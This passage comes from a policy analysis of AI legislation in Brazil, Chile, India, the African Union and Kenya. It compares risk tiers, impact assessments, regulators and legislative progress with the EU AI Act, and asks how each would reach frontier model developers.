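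The change from "must" to "may" made the preliminary assessment optional, but it weakened the bill less than it might have. In the 2023 version, the duty to assess a system's impact arose when the preliminary assessment classed the system as high-risk. Under the Senate text, the high-risk duties apply to the listed uses whether or not anyone has assessed them. A regulator can also ask for a preliminary assessment, and the coordinating authority can reclassify an AI system after hearing the company. However, the Senate gave up the requirement for a written record. For example, admissions software is high-risk only if it is a "determining factor" in choosing students, and a company that decides its product is not one does not have to record why.

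Frontier developers do not have this option, because Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to carry out the assessment, including for what the bill calls systemic risk. On this point, the bill is therefore stricter with the company that trains a large model than with the one that builds a recruitment tool on it.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its developer or applicator must complete an algorithmic impact assessment that sets out the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures taken to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. Whoever completes the assessment must update it over the life of the system, and developers must share theirs with the sector's regulator. The conclusions become public, apart from trade secrets. Anyone in the supply chain who later discovers an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights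 must report it at once.

A public body must stop using the system if it cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks, but companies have no such duty. A speaker at the special committee's eleventh hearing proposed extending the rule to everyone, according to a summary by the Câmara dos Deputados.

The bill departs most from the EU's law in this assessment. The EU's main instrument is the conformity assessment. It also requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but mainly from public bodies and a few kinds of private deployer, such as banks and insurers. Brazil's bill instead requires a rights assessment for every high-risk system, and it lets regulators accredit outside bodies to check conformity without obliging companies to use them. The Brazilian version could well be more demanding for a hospital or an employer. Like the EU's high-risk duties, though, it covers a particular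 use of a model and not the model's wider capabilities.

### The rights of affected people

The Brazilian jurists put rights for people affected by AI systems near the start of their draft, and the Senate kept them there, in Articles 5 to 11. The European Commission's 2021 proposal gave those people no rights.

Under the Senate text, everyone has the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, the right to privacy, and protection against unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system also have the right to a free explanation, in simple language, of its decisions, recommendations and predictions, to contest them, and to ask for a human to review them. People can enforce all these rights before an administrative body or in court, individually or as a group.

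These provisions draw on Brazil's 2018 data protection law. That law entitles people to a review of decisions made solely by automated means, but since 2019 it has not required a human to carry out the review. The AI bill would restore that requirement for high-risk systems. Because the 2018 law followed the GDPR, the rights chapter is better described as European privacy law, adapted in Brazil and then applied to AI, than as purely Brazilian.

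The bill requires human oversight separately from review on request, but makes an exception where oversight is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must then find an effective alternative. The Senate limited the rights to explanation, contestation and human review to high-risk systems, while the 2023 version gave them to people affected by any system whose decisions had legal or similarly significant effects. A loan applicant turned down by credit-scoring software might lose these rights, because the Senate text no longer lists credit scoring as high-risk. She would have to argue that credit is an essential service, which is listed, or rely on the data protection law.

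### What the Senate changed, and how much of it was lobbying

The Chamber has apparently not published its own version, so the table compares the bill as introduced with the text the Senate passed. The last column gives the nearest rule in the EU Act.

| Subject | Bill as introduced, 2023 | Senate text, 2024 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for every system | Optional, except for developers of general-purpose and generative systems | No general duty |
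| Predicting who will commit crimes | High risk | Partly banned, partly high risk | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Live biometric identification in public | Only under a specific federal law and with a court's permission | Banned, with four exceptions | Banned for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| Credit scoring | High risk | Not listed | High risk, except for detecting fraud |
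| Explanation, contestation and human review | For decisions with significant effects | For high-risk systems | A right to explanation, for most listed high-risk uses |
| Assessment of effects on rights | Every high-risk system | Every high-risk system, though regulators may relax the duty | Some deployers only |
| Liability for damage | Strict for high-risk systems | Existing consumer and civil law | Not covered |
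| Regulator | For the government to choose | Data protection authority, with sector regulators | AI Office and national authorities |

The Senate also narrowed several entries on the high-risk list. The 2023 text classed safety systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk unconditionally. Under the Senate text, such a system is high-risk only when it is decisive for the outcome and there is a significant risk to people's physical integrity and of interrupting essential services. The Senate added a similar condition to the entry on health.

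Most of these changes eased the burden on companies, which had pressed for a lighter bill. Speakers at the Senate committee's hearing on self-regulation in September 2024 included a lawyer for the CNI and an executive of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington. The text that passed has a section on self-regulation that lets companies form associations to set technical criteria for their own systems.

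An opinion in the Senado Federal's files describes one amendment that would have deleted the preliminary assessment, another that would have removed the ban on real-time biometric identification, and a third that would have taken court systems with human supervision off the high-risk list. The committee accepted none of the three, even in part. The preliminary assessment stayed in the bill, but its opponents got a text that lets companies skip it. Another opinion describes a failed attempt to strike out the protections for workers. A later one records that a proposal to give employers' confederations three seats in the regulatory system also failed.

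Industry pressure probably explains much of the weakening of the risk tiers, but it cannot explain the text as a whole, and this evidence does not prove that lobbying caused each change. The looser rules on biometric identification serve the police more than the software industry, and the fight over social media algorithms was as much about free speech as about the cost of compliance. The Senate also made the bill stricter in places, adding bans and the section on general-purpose and generative AI, which the 2023 version lacked.

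### Who would supervise the law

The bill provides for a National System for Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA) rather than a single AI regulator. The SIA links the data protection authority (ANPD) with existing sector regulators. It also includes a council for cooperation among regulators and a committee of experts.

The ANPD would coordinate the network without authority over the other regulators. In a legal opinion on the SIA, Palma (2025) writes that the coordinating authority runs the system, issues general rules for the whole country, and acts as the residual regulator, with full powers over any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. The sector regulators write the specific rules for their fields, draw up the detailed lists of high-risk systems and receive the impact assessments.

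If a bank used a frontier model to decide who may open an account, the central bank would presumably supervise that use. No Brazilian regulator is responsible for general-purpose models themselves, so the model's developer would most likely answer to the ANPD, which covers whatever no sectoral regulator does. A developer whose model is used in banking, health and telecommunications could still receive requests from several authorities, whereas in the EU only the AI Office supervises the rules for general-purpose models.

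Many duties would also take effect only after regulators act. For example, companies would have to report serious security incidents only once the sector regulator had set a deadline and defined what counts as serious.

The SIA also has a constitutional weakness. Article 45 only authorises the executive to establish it. Under Brazil's constitution, only the President can propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies, but a senator proposed Bill 2338. A company facing a fine could argue that Congress had no power to give the ANPD its new role through that bill.

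This is probably why the executive sent Congress its own bill on 8 December 2025. IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), from the Brazilian lawyers' institute, says that the bill establishes the SIA and that the ANPD has meanwhile become a full regulatory agency. The executive's name for the network puts "development" before regulation and governance, which suggests that the government also wants the SIA to promote AI. The challenge to the regulator's powers would be much weaker if Congress passed both bills. If it passed only Bill 2338, the duties would become law, but the regulator's powers could still be challenged.

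### Stalled in the Chamber

The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for the bill in April 2025, with 34 seats according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). Luísa Canziani became its chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur. The committee planned hearings until September 2025, followed by a report by Ribeiro, a debate and a vote (*Plano de Trabalho*, 2025).

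The hearings went roughly to plan. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and training organisation, counted twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September. It also sent the committee draft wording on rights, risk categories, impact assessments and the SIA in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). The consultations continued past the planned date with a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarised for the committee in *Informação Técnica*.

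On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. He told journalists that Ribeiro's report was unfinished, that other business was blocking the agenda and that the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) gave the same account. The talks matter because a bill that the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes. If the two houses agreed on a text beforehand, that last stage could take days. Without an agreement, the Senate could restore its own version.

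A week later Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on incentives for data centres, and ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still promoting the subject during the campaign in August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). On 1 October the Senate's news service counted 37 other proposals attached to the AI bill (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

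The election had no visible effect on the bill's progress. On 23 November, seven weeks after the first round, a columnist for the news site Metrópoles wrote that it was still stalled in the Chamber. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames a group of deputies close to the large technology companies. In his account, the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible, then strip the bill of substance and leave the difficult questions to later regulation.

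Leitão's evidence is stronger for another bill, on competition in digital markets. Deputy Nikolas Ferreira celebrated keeping that bill off the agenda in November. He is also a full member of the special committee on AI, so he is well placed to slow the AI bill too. But Motta's reasons in June were more ordinary, and an unfinished report is enough to explain why there was no vote that month, though it explains less well why there was still none in November.

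The present legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's rules require most pending bills to be shelved then but exempt those from the Senate or the executive, so both Bill 2338 and the executive's bill on the SIA should survive. The special committee will end with the legislature, as all temporary committees do. If the Chamber hasn't voted by then, the next legislature will have to form a new committee or take the bill straight to the floor, and a new rapporteur could start the text over. The deputies will elect the Chamber's president in February 2027, and the winner will have the most influence over when the bill comes to a vote.

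## Chile and India: a bill being rewritten and a law not yet drafted

Chile has a bill with four risk tiers much like the EU's, but its government is trying to replace it. India has no AI law and no published draft, though its technology minister now says the country needs a law. Neither country therefore has risk-tier duties that could apply to a frontier developer today.

### The bill from President Boric's government

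President Gabriel Boric's government introduced its AI bill on 7 May 2024, with the backing of eleven ministries. Members of the Chamber of Deputies had proposed a motion on the same subject a year earlier. Congress merged the two and used the government's text as the base, according to *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the science ministry's handover report. The ministry considered the earlier motion too restrictive because it set out principles and prohibitions but did nothing to encourage AI development.

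The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and no evident risk. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) summarises the Senate's explanation that the more harm a system can cause, the more duties its developer or user has. The bill would ban social scoring, manipulation that causes harm, and real-time remote biometric recognition in public spaces, with narrow exceptions. Systems for education, employment, health and public order would face strict limits and heavier duties. The bill also includes transparency duties, such as identifying AI-generated content. It covers foreign companies only if they are domiciled in Chile, and its fines go up to about US$1.4 million.

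Much of the work of supervising compliance, auditing high-risk systems and imposing the fines would go to the Personal Data Protection Agency, a public body that Chile created by a 2024 law. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) reports that critics told the Chamber the bill gave the agency broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. The original text also provided for a technical council on AI, but the deputies removed it.

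The government's cost estimate was very low, covering a single new post for a head of department in the science ministry. The Chamber's finance committee still recommended rejecting the article that funded the post, and the government later deleted it to save money.

The Chamber approved the bill in general in 2025 by 63 votes to 47, with six abstentions. A committee then went through more than a hundred amendments and finished on 6 October. On the floor, deputies asked for separate votes on parts of the text, and as a result the bill, which had started with 32 permanent articles, reached the Senate with 18. It kept the classification of uses by risk and a set of infringements and penalties. The outgoing ministry based its advice for the next government on the committee's version, not the shorter one the Senate had received.

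### A European structure without the rules for models

Chile's bill borrows its risk tiers and its list of regulated parties from EU law. Its four tiers match the EU's: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. Their names are closer to the European Commission's public explanations than to the AI Act itself, which never uses "limited risk" as a legal category. The bill also places duties on importers and distributors as well as providers and deployers. This list comes from European product-safety law, and a drafter starting from scratch would have had little reason to choose it.

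The drafters may have borrowed some of the bill's definitions from a ready-made text. One critic pointed out that the bill defined an "emotion recognition system" but never mentioned such systems again, whereas the EU Act needs the definition because it restricts them. Another witness told the Chamber that many of the bill's terms resembled the EU's but had no equivalent in Chilean law. The unused definition could also be left over from a rule that was removed during redrafting.

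The Senate's summary mentions no separate duties for general-purpose models, the same gap as in Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Chilean officials knew how much the country depended on the companies that build these models. A June 2025 presentation of the bill, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), warned that a few companies and countries controlled cloud services, chips and foundation models (large models on which others build products). But it treated this concentration as a problem of local development and autonomy, and the bill's risk tiers do not address it.

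The science ministry said it followed international models to make Chilean rules compatible with those of the EU and UNESCO, so that AI products from Chile would meet other markets' requirements and be easier to export. This statement is better evidence of a market-access motive than anything in Vietnam's law. But the ministry made it in a report on its own achievements, and the benefit would probably be small because exporters must meet the EU's requirements anyway.

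### An argument against tiers from the Catholic University

Amunátegui and colleagues, two lawyers and a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, argue that Chile should give up legal risk tiers because a general-purpose model has no single use to classify. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists surgeons raises questions of medical liability. In their view, a single law for both will regulate one too lightly and the other too heavily, and will clash with existing rules for banks, hospitals and transport. They compare a framework law on AI to a framework law on electricity or mathematics.

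They propose amending each sector's laws where there are gaps and replacing the tiers with technical standards for how developers build models. Public bodies would have to use systems that had already passed an audit or test.

The argument is weaker against tiers for systems than it first appears, because European-style tiers classify the finished surgical tool and not the model inside it, so the two chatbots would have different duties. It works much better as an explanation of why tiers fail to reach a model's developer. General standards for building models would come closer to regulating frontier developers than Boric's bill does, if Chile could write them and check that foreign companies followed them.

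Companies also criticised the bill. Amazon told the Chamber that the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad, and ALAI, an association of internet companies in Latin America, warned of administrative overload. Both wanted fewer duties, unlike the three academics, who wanted different ones.

### The Kast government's replacement

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruente" (incongruous) and objected that it followed European legislation centred on risk prevention and prohibitions, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). T13 reported that on 30 August the government was days away from presenting a complete replacement, which would draw on the approaches of the United States and Singapore and aim to attract investment and innovation. A week later, *Las advertencias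 que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

The examples of Singapore and the United States give a drafter little guidance. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the best-known state law on frontier developers, California's 2025 law, imposes duties that Boric's bill lacks. Singapore's 2023 strategy called for tiered measures based on risk. Japan's 2025 AI law may be a closer match for what Lincolao described, as it sets out principles and responsibilities and does not classify systems by risk.

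The replacement took much longer than the minister had promised. She missed a deadline at the end of September and was still preparing the text in early October. Cooperativa.cl's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) described it as more flexible and "sin categorías de riesgo" (without risk categories). The Senate's committee on science and the future gave up waiting and unanimously approved Boric's bill in general, in a vote that Gandolfi's *Ley de IA en Chile* (2026) dates to 26 October. The committee proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

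A vote in general endorses the idea of legislating and leaves the individual articles open. The senators' unanimity therefore does not show that they support the European tiers, since they may have voted yes only because they were tired of waiting for a law.

Part of the delay came from inside the government. Officials in the finance ministry, the ministry that handles relations with Congress, and the president's team of advisers raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft, according to Cooperativa.cl's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One objection was to a tax break that would have let technology companies write off 100% of an investment early, reducing public revenue.

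Chile's government filed the replacement on 4 December. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes it as an enabling framework law that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It concentrates on the state's role and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Two of the more contentious subjects, the tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works, are left for later debate. Minister Lincolao said the text enshrines the freedom to innovate.

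The risk tiers have probably been dropped. The minister's draft had none in October, and they would serve little purpose in a law that requires no authorisation and sets no penalties of its own. But the published summary of the filed text does not mention whether tiers remain, so the text could still include a reduced version, such as one for public bodies only.

The replacement shares some features with the Catholic University proposal, including the focus on the state and the reliance on sectoral law. But it keeps the general framework law that the academics opposed, and nothing published about it mentions their standards for building models. If the Senate adopts it, a frontier developer in Chile would probably be subject only to laws on matters such as consumer protection and personal data, along with any separate statute such as the deepfake bill described in Cooperativa.cl's *Diputados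 aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). That would be a large change for a Chilean hospital or employer that uses AI, but a much smaller one for the frontier developer, which had few duties under the tiers.

The replacement is still a proposed amendment, so Boric's text remains the bill until senators vote to change it. The committee and then the full Senate must vote on the articles. If they alter the bill, it returns to the Chamber, and a joint committee of both houses tries to resolve any disagreement. The Chamber that approved the tiers in 2025 was replaced after elections that November, so its vote is a poor guide to whether the current deputies would defend them.

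### India's reliance on existing law

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published in November 2025, are voluntary and did not start from a European text. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) describes their approach as based on principles, with trust and people at the centre. The seven principles, which include "innovation over restraint", came from a committee of India's central bank that had written them for the financial sector.

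The guidelines concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing statutes covered many of the harms. The Information Technology Act applies to online platforms, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 to personal data, and consumer law to misleading or defective services. The guidelines recommended amending these laws where they left gaps. For example, it is unclear whether a company whose model writes its own answers counts as an "intermediary", a category that Parliament designed for companies that carry other people's content.

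The guidelines classify AI risks by type of harm, such as malicious use, discrimination and loss of control. They do not sort systems into legal tiers with different duties, so little in them comes from the EU beyond a general focus on risk.

MeitY briefly tried a much stricter approach in March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After protests from start-ups and investors, the ministry withdrew the permission requirement within about two weeks. The requirement would have depended on how well a developer had tested its model, regardless of the model's use. If MeitY had enforced it against the largest companies, it would have controlled their releases more directly than any of the risk tiers in Latin America.

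### A change of mind in 2026

The first signs of a change came in April, when officials expected a new government body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). The framework would cover developers of large and small language models and anyone else offering AI tools in India. In July, officials said a separate law might be needed.

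On 8 October the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It would focus on safety but also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and retraining for workers (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). Vaishnaw said industry had to take "the primary responsibility" for these risks. The paper would form the basis for regulations, but he also said a law alone could not regulate AI (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). He called for a "techno-legal" approach, which relies on technical safeguards as well as legal rules. India already had binding rules on AI-generated content, which it had tightened in February.

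Two weeks later, on 23 October, the minister went further and said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The article noted that the government had said only months earlier that it saw no need for a law covering all sectors. The newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also reported that consultations would begin in the coming weeks.

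The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments, and linked it to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. In the preceding days, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that they were restricting access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography.

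India therefore has no risk-tier law, draft or consultation paper to assess. Any forecast of what its law will contain has to rely on officials' statements and on how India has treated European regulatory models before.

### Whether India would borrow the European design

India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, made the clearest official case for a European-style design in July 2023. It recommended a risk-based framework for AI in all sectors, with legally binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people and an independent statutory authority to oversee it. Under voluntary principles, a person who loses a loan or a welfare payment to a faulty system has nothing to enforce. A high-risk tier would at least oblige someone to test the system and keep records. India's large software exporters might also find a similar Indian law cheap to follow, because their European customers will need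 compliant products anyway.

MeitY takes the opposite view in its guidelines. It would rather use existing laws, and it fears that broad duties would burden Indian companies before anyone knows which harms are common. The EU's postponement of its own high-risk duties has since strengthened MeitY's case.

India's experience with data protection also suggests that it would not copy the EU's AI law closely. A government committee drafted a privacy bill in 2018 that owed much to the GDPR, and the government introduced a version of it in 2019. It withdrew that bill in 2022 and passed a much shorter law in 2023. The final act kept some European ideas, such as consent and a duty to report breaches, but gave the government wide powers to grant exemptions. An Indian AI law could well be similar, using the term "high risk" without the long list of duties that the EU attaches to it.

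In his remarks on 8 October, the minister listed harms and said who should deal with them, but did not propose sorting systems by use. The framework officials described in April would apply to companies because they develop or offer AI. A full copy of the European tiers therefore looks unlikely, although a broader law could still include a short list of high-risk uses.

### Frontier models and a law based on uses

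Several of the dangers that worry Indian officials are hard to address with risk tiers based on use. A person can become dependent on a general chat assistant, or use one to break into a computer network, even though its provider did not sell it for a high-risk purpose. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption has that ability before anyone builds a product on it. A law that regulated only uses would address such dangers late or not at all.

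EU legislators had to add rules for models to a bill about uses, but India could include them from the start because it has not yet drafted a law. If MeitY is holding back its paper because of what the newest models can do, the eventual proposal could include duties for developers, such as testing before release or reporting serious incidents. Those duties would be more likely to constrain a frontier developer than a careful copy of the EU's high-risk tier.

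The ministry's explanation may also be convenient. The paper was already a month late when the ministry offered that explanation, and ministries miss deadlines for many ordinary reasons. Concern about advanced models could equally persuade the government that the technology is moving too fast for a law, a view close to the one it held a year earlier.

India could also act on the concern without regulating developers. The government may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Foreign developers would lose some customers under such a policy, but they would not have to test, change or disclose anything. The policy could affect their conduct if India offered access to those sectors in return for inspections or information, but no official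 has proposed this.

Replacing foreign models would also be hard. Vaishnaw put the government's demand for graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, at 10,000, while the largest private computing clusters have hundreds of thousands. As long as Indian companies and public bodies rely on foreign frontier models for their best results, the government has reason both to want rules for the developers and to avoid driving them away.

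## The African Union's strategy and its members' bills

At the end of 2025 no African state had a comprehensive AI law in force. Kenya's Senate has since taken up a bill with four European-style risk tiers, but a Senate committee wants to drop the bill. The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted an AI strategy in 2024 that binds neither companies nor governments.

### Guidance from the AU

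The EU can pass regulations, such as the AI Act, that apply directly in all its member states. The AU has no comparable legislature, and its Pan-African Parliament only advises. Binding duties for AI companies would have to come from national laws or from a treaty, which would apply only in the countries that ratified it.

African technology ministers approved the strategy in June 2024, and the AU's Executive Council approved it in July, according to the Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. The OECD's policy database lists its implementation period as 2025 to 2030. In *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King’ori expect it to guide countries writing their own AI rules.

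The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is mainly a plan for economic development. The risks it lists include biased systems trained on data from richer countries, disinformation, surveillance and job losses. It recommends that governments write national AI strategies, set up governance mechanisms and develop "innovative and agile regulatory instruments" for the safety and security of advanced AI systems. The last recommendation comes closest to addressing frontier models, but it specifies no test, threshold or deadline. The strategy mentions the EU's AI Act in a survey of regional initiatives, alongside a Southeast Asian guide and a Latin American declaration. That survey does not recommend that members copy the Act.

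In the strategy's call for action, the African Union asks the private sector as a whole to invest in AI and to help Africa build datasets, computing power and skills. It makes no separate request of foreign developers. A frontier developer could respond by paying for training courses, without changing how it tests or releases a model. The AU Commission is also supposed to hold an annual conference on AI safety and set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The conference and expert group could help governments learn about frontier models but would give them no power over developers.

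### How long a treaty can take

The AU has used a treaty for digital rules before, adopting the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection in June 2014. The convention needed 15 ratifications and entered into force in June 2023, almost nine years later. Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa were not among the first 15 states to ratify it, so it did not bind them. The states that ratified it still needed their own laws and data protection authorities. At the same pace, an AI treaty adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2036.

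National data protection laws spread much faster. The AU's strategy reports that the number of African countries with such a law more than doubled in a decade, and Kenya passed its own in 2019 without ratifying the convention. If African countries end up with similar AI rules, it will probably be because their parliaments copied each other or the EU. Regional blocs could also align their members' rules. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, adopted a binding act on data protection in 2010 and could do the same for AI.

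### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator from the president's party, sponsored Kenya's bill. It was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Two weeks before publication, the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition, iAfrica reported. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality.

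Kenya's bill sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The EU's Act lists the practices it bans and the uses it treats as high-risk, but Kenya's bill leaves most of this to regulations. It prohibits systems that pose "severe threats" without naming any. The technology minister (Cabinet Secretary) would define the categories on the recommendation of a new Artificial Intelligence Commissioner.

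One clause defines high-risk systems as those used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Agriculture is not on the EU's list. Another clause defines them as systems that pose significant risks to health, safety, rights or society. A system can meet one definition but not the other. For example, a program that reminds patients of clinic appointments is used in healthcare but poses little risk.

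Anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its impact on human rights before deployment. They would also have to make its decisions explainable, protect it against attack, and keep records of its training datasets, inputs, outputs and performance for at least five years. Providers would have to send the Commissioner a compliance report every year.

The Commissioner would head an independent office with powers to inspect systems, demand records and issue enforcement notices. The President would appoint the Commissioner with Parliament's approval, and could remove them for reasons such as incompetence if the Cabinet Secretary recommended it. This would give a minister some influence over a supposedly independent regulator. The office would also keep a public register of high-risk systems. The clauses reproduced by the law firm Oraro do not require a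 company to register its system before launch, though regulations might add that duty.

### What Kenya borrowed

The bill's supporters were open about the European influence. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that one of the Commissioner's tasks would be to align Kenya with global standards, including the EU's AI Act.

The wording of Kenya's bill confirms that it draws on the EU's AI Act. Its definition of a provider follows the EU's closely, down to placing a system on the market "under their own name or trademark", but the EU's definition also covers anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model. The bill's names for the two lower risk tiers come from the European Commission's public explanations of the Act, as they do in Chile's bill.

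Much of the rest comes from Kenyan law. A clause on the new office's budget provides for reserve funds as "the Data Commissioner may deem fit", although the Data Commissioner runs a different office. The drafters evidently copied the clause from Kenya's Data Protection Act and forgot to change the title. The cross-references also contain errors. The offences are in clause 35, but the penalties apply to offences under section 34, which only requires public bodies to comply with the law. A defendant could exploit that mistake if Parliament left it in.

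Kenya's bill has no compute threshold and no duties specific to general-purpose models. It defines generative AI but uses the term only in its definition of synthetic media. Two broader clauses could still affect a frontier developer that offers a chat assistant in Kenya. Anyone who designs an AI system would have to make it enhance human capabilities rather than replace them. Providers of systems likely to affect employment would have to assess potential job losses and take measures such as retraining. Neither duty is in the EU's Act, and neither would require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

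### The committee's rejection

The Senate's technology committee was due to report by 2 May. In October it rejected the bill because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. It feared the bill would drive local developers out of the market.

The bill's text largely supports the committee. Ngugi describes Kenya's AI industry as start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending and education. All four fall within the critical sectors of the bill, which has no exemption for small companies. Offences under the bill carry up to two years in prison, and directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

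The record-keeping duty would be especially hard to meet. A start-up that builds a crop-advice chatbot on a foreign company's model would have to keep records of training datasets it has probably never seen. A lenient regulator might ask only for the data the start-up added itself, but the clause does not set that limit. Unlike the EU's model rules, Kenya's bill does not require a model's developer to inform the companies that build on it, so the start-up would owe the regulator information it had no legal right to obtain.

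The Standard's opinion article *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* warned that rules designed for billion-dollar companies could also apply to small projects. As under the EU's tiers, the bill's high-risk duties would fall mostly on the start-up rather than on the developer of the model it uses.

The bill provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under supervision, so a critic quoted by The Standard went too far in saying it did nothing to help innovation. Ngugi's article mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither is in the clauses that Oraro reproduces. The bill does allow administrative fines and leaves their size to regulations.

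The committee's objections are also better reasons to amend the bill than to abandon it. Senators could have exempted small companies from some duties, phased the duties in as Peru did, or required model developers to supply the records. If a faulty system denies someone a loan or medical treatment, that person needs protection whatever the size of the company. The Data Protection Act provides some protection, but it was not written for AI.

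### A national policy first

In December the committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill until Kenya has a national AI policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026). The government has already drafted a policy for AI and other emerging technologies and invited comments on it until 4 August, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

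Ministers could use a policy to settle some questions that the bill handles badly. Oraro's lawyers warn that the new Commissioner's work would overlap with that of the data protection office and the cybercrime agencies. Ministers could divide the work before Parliament creates another regulator. However, a policy would not bind companies, and neither does Kenya's existing national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. The committee's approach could therefore delay any legal duties for years.

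The government had seemed in more of a hurry. In a July speech, Raymond Omollo, a senior interior ministry official, warned that AI could be used to manipulate public opinion before the coming general election. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, took the speech as a sign that the government did not want to wait for a crisis before regulating. But that concern is mostly about deepfakes and cyberattacks, which Kenya could address with narrower laws.

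The committee can only recommend, so the bill remains formally before the Senate. If senators revived it, the National Assembly would also have to pass it. Kenya's constitution reserves bills that impose charges on public funds for the Assembly, so the Assembly might object to a senator's proposal for a new office. Any bill still pending when Parliament's term ends at the election due in August 2027 will lapse.

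### Plans in other member states

Nigeria has instead included AI in a wider bill on the digital economy and online government. When officials described the bill around the turn of 2026, it had not yet become law. It would put stricter controls on high-risk systems in areas such as finance, public administration and surveillance, and require their developers to submit annual impact assessments. The focus on high-risk uses resembles the EU's, but the annual assessments are closer to the yearly reports in Kenya's bill. Descriptions of the Nigerian bill include no separate duties for general-purpose models.

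Nigeria may matter more to frontier developers than Kenya does. It has Africa's largest population, and its regulators have already penalised Meta under consumer and data protection law. A Nigerian law that imposed duties on model developers would be a better test of African influence than one that only lengthened the list of high-risk uses.

Other governments were at earlier stages in 2025. Angola consulted the public on a draft AI law, Namibia was preparing a bill, and Morocco announced a general framework law on digital matters. These plans show that interest in regulation extends beyond Kenya, but they are weak evidence that European tiers are spreading, since a government can announce an AI law long before deciding what it will contain.

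### Poor fit or a shared position

Some people in Kenyan technology policy considered Nyamu's bill premature and too influenced by the EU's approach, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. The tiers are fairly easy to adapt. Kenya's drafters added agriculture, an obvious choice where so many people farm, and another government could add mobile money or local languages.

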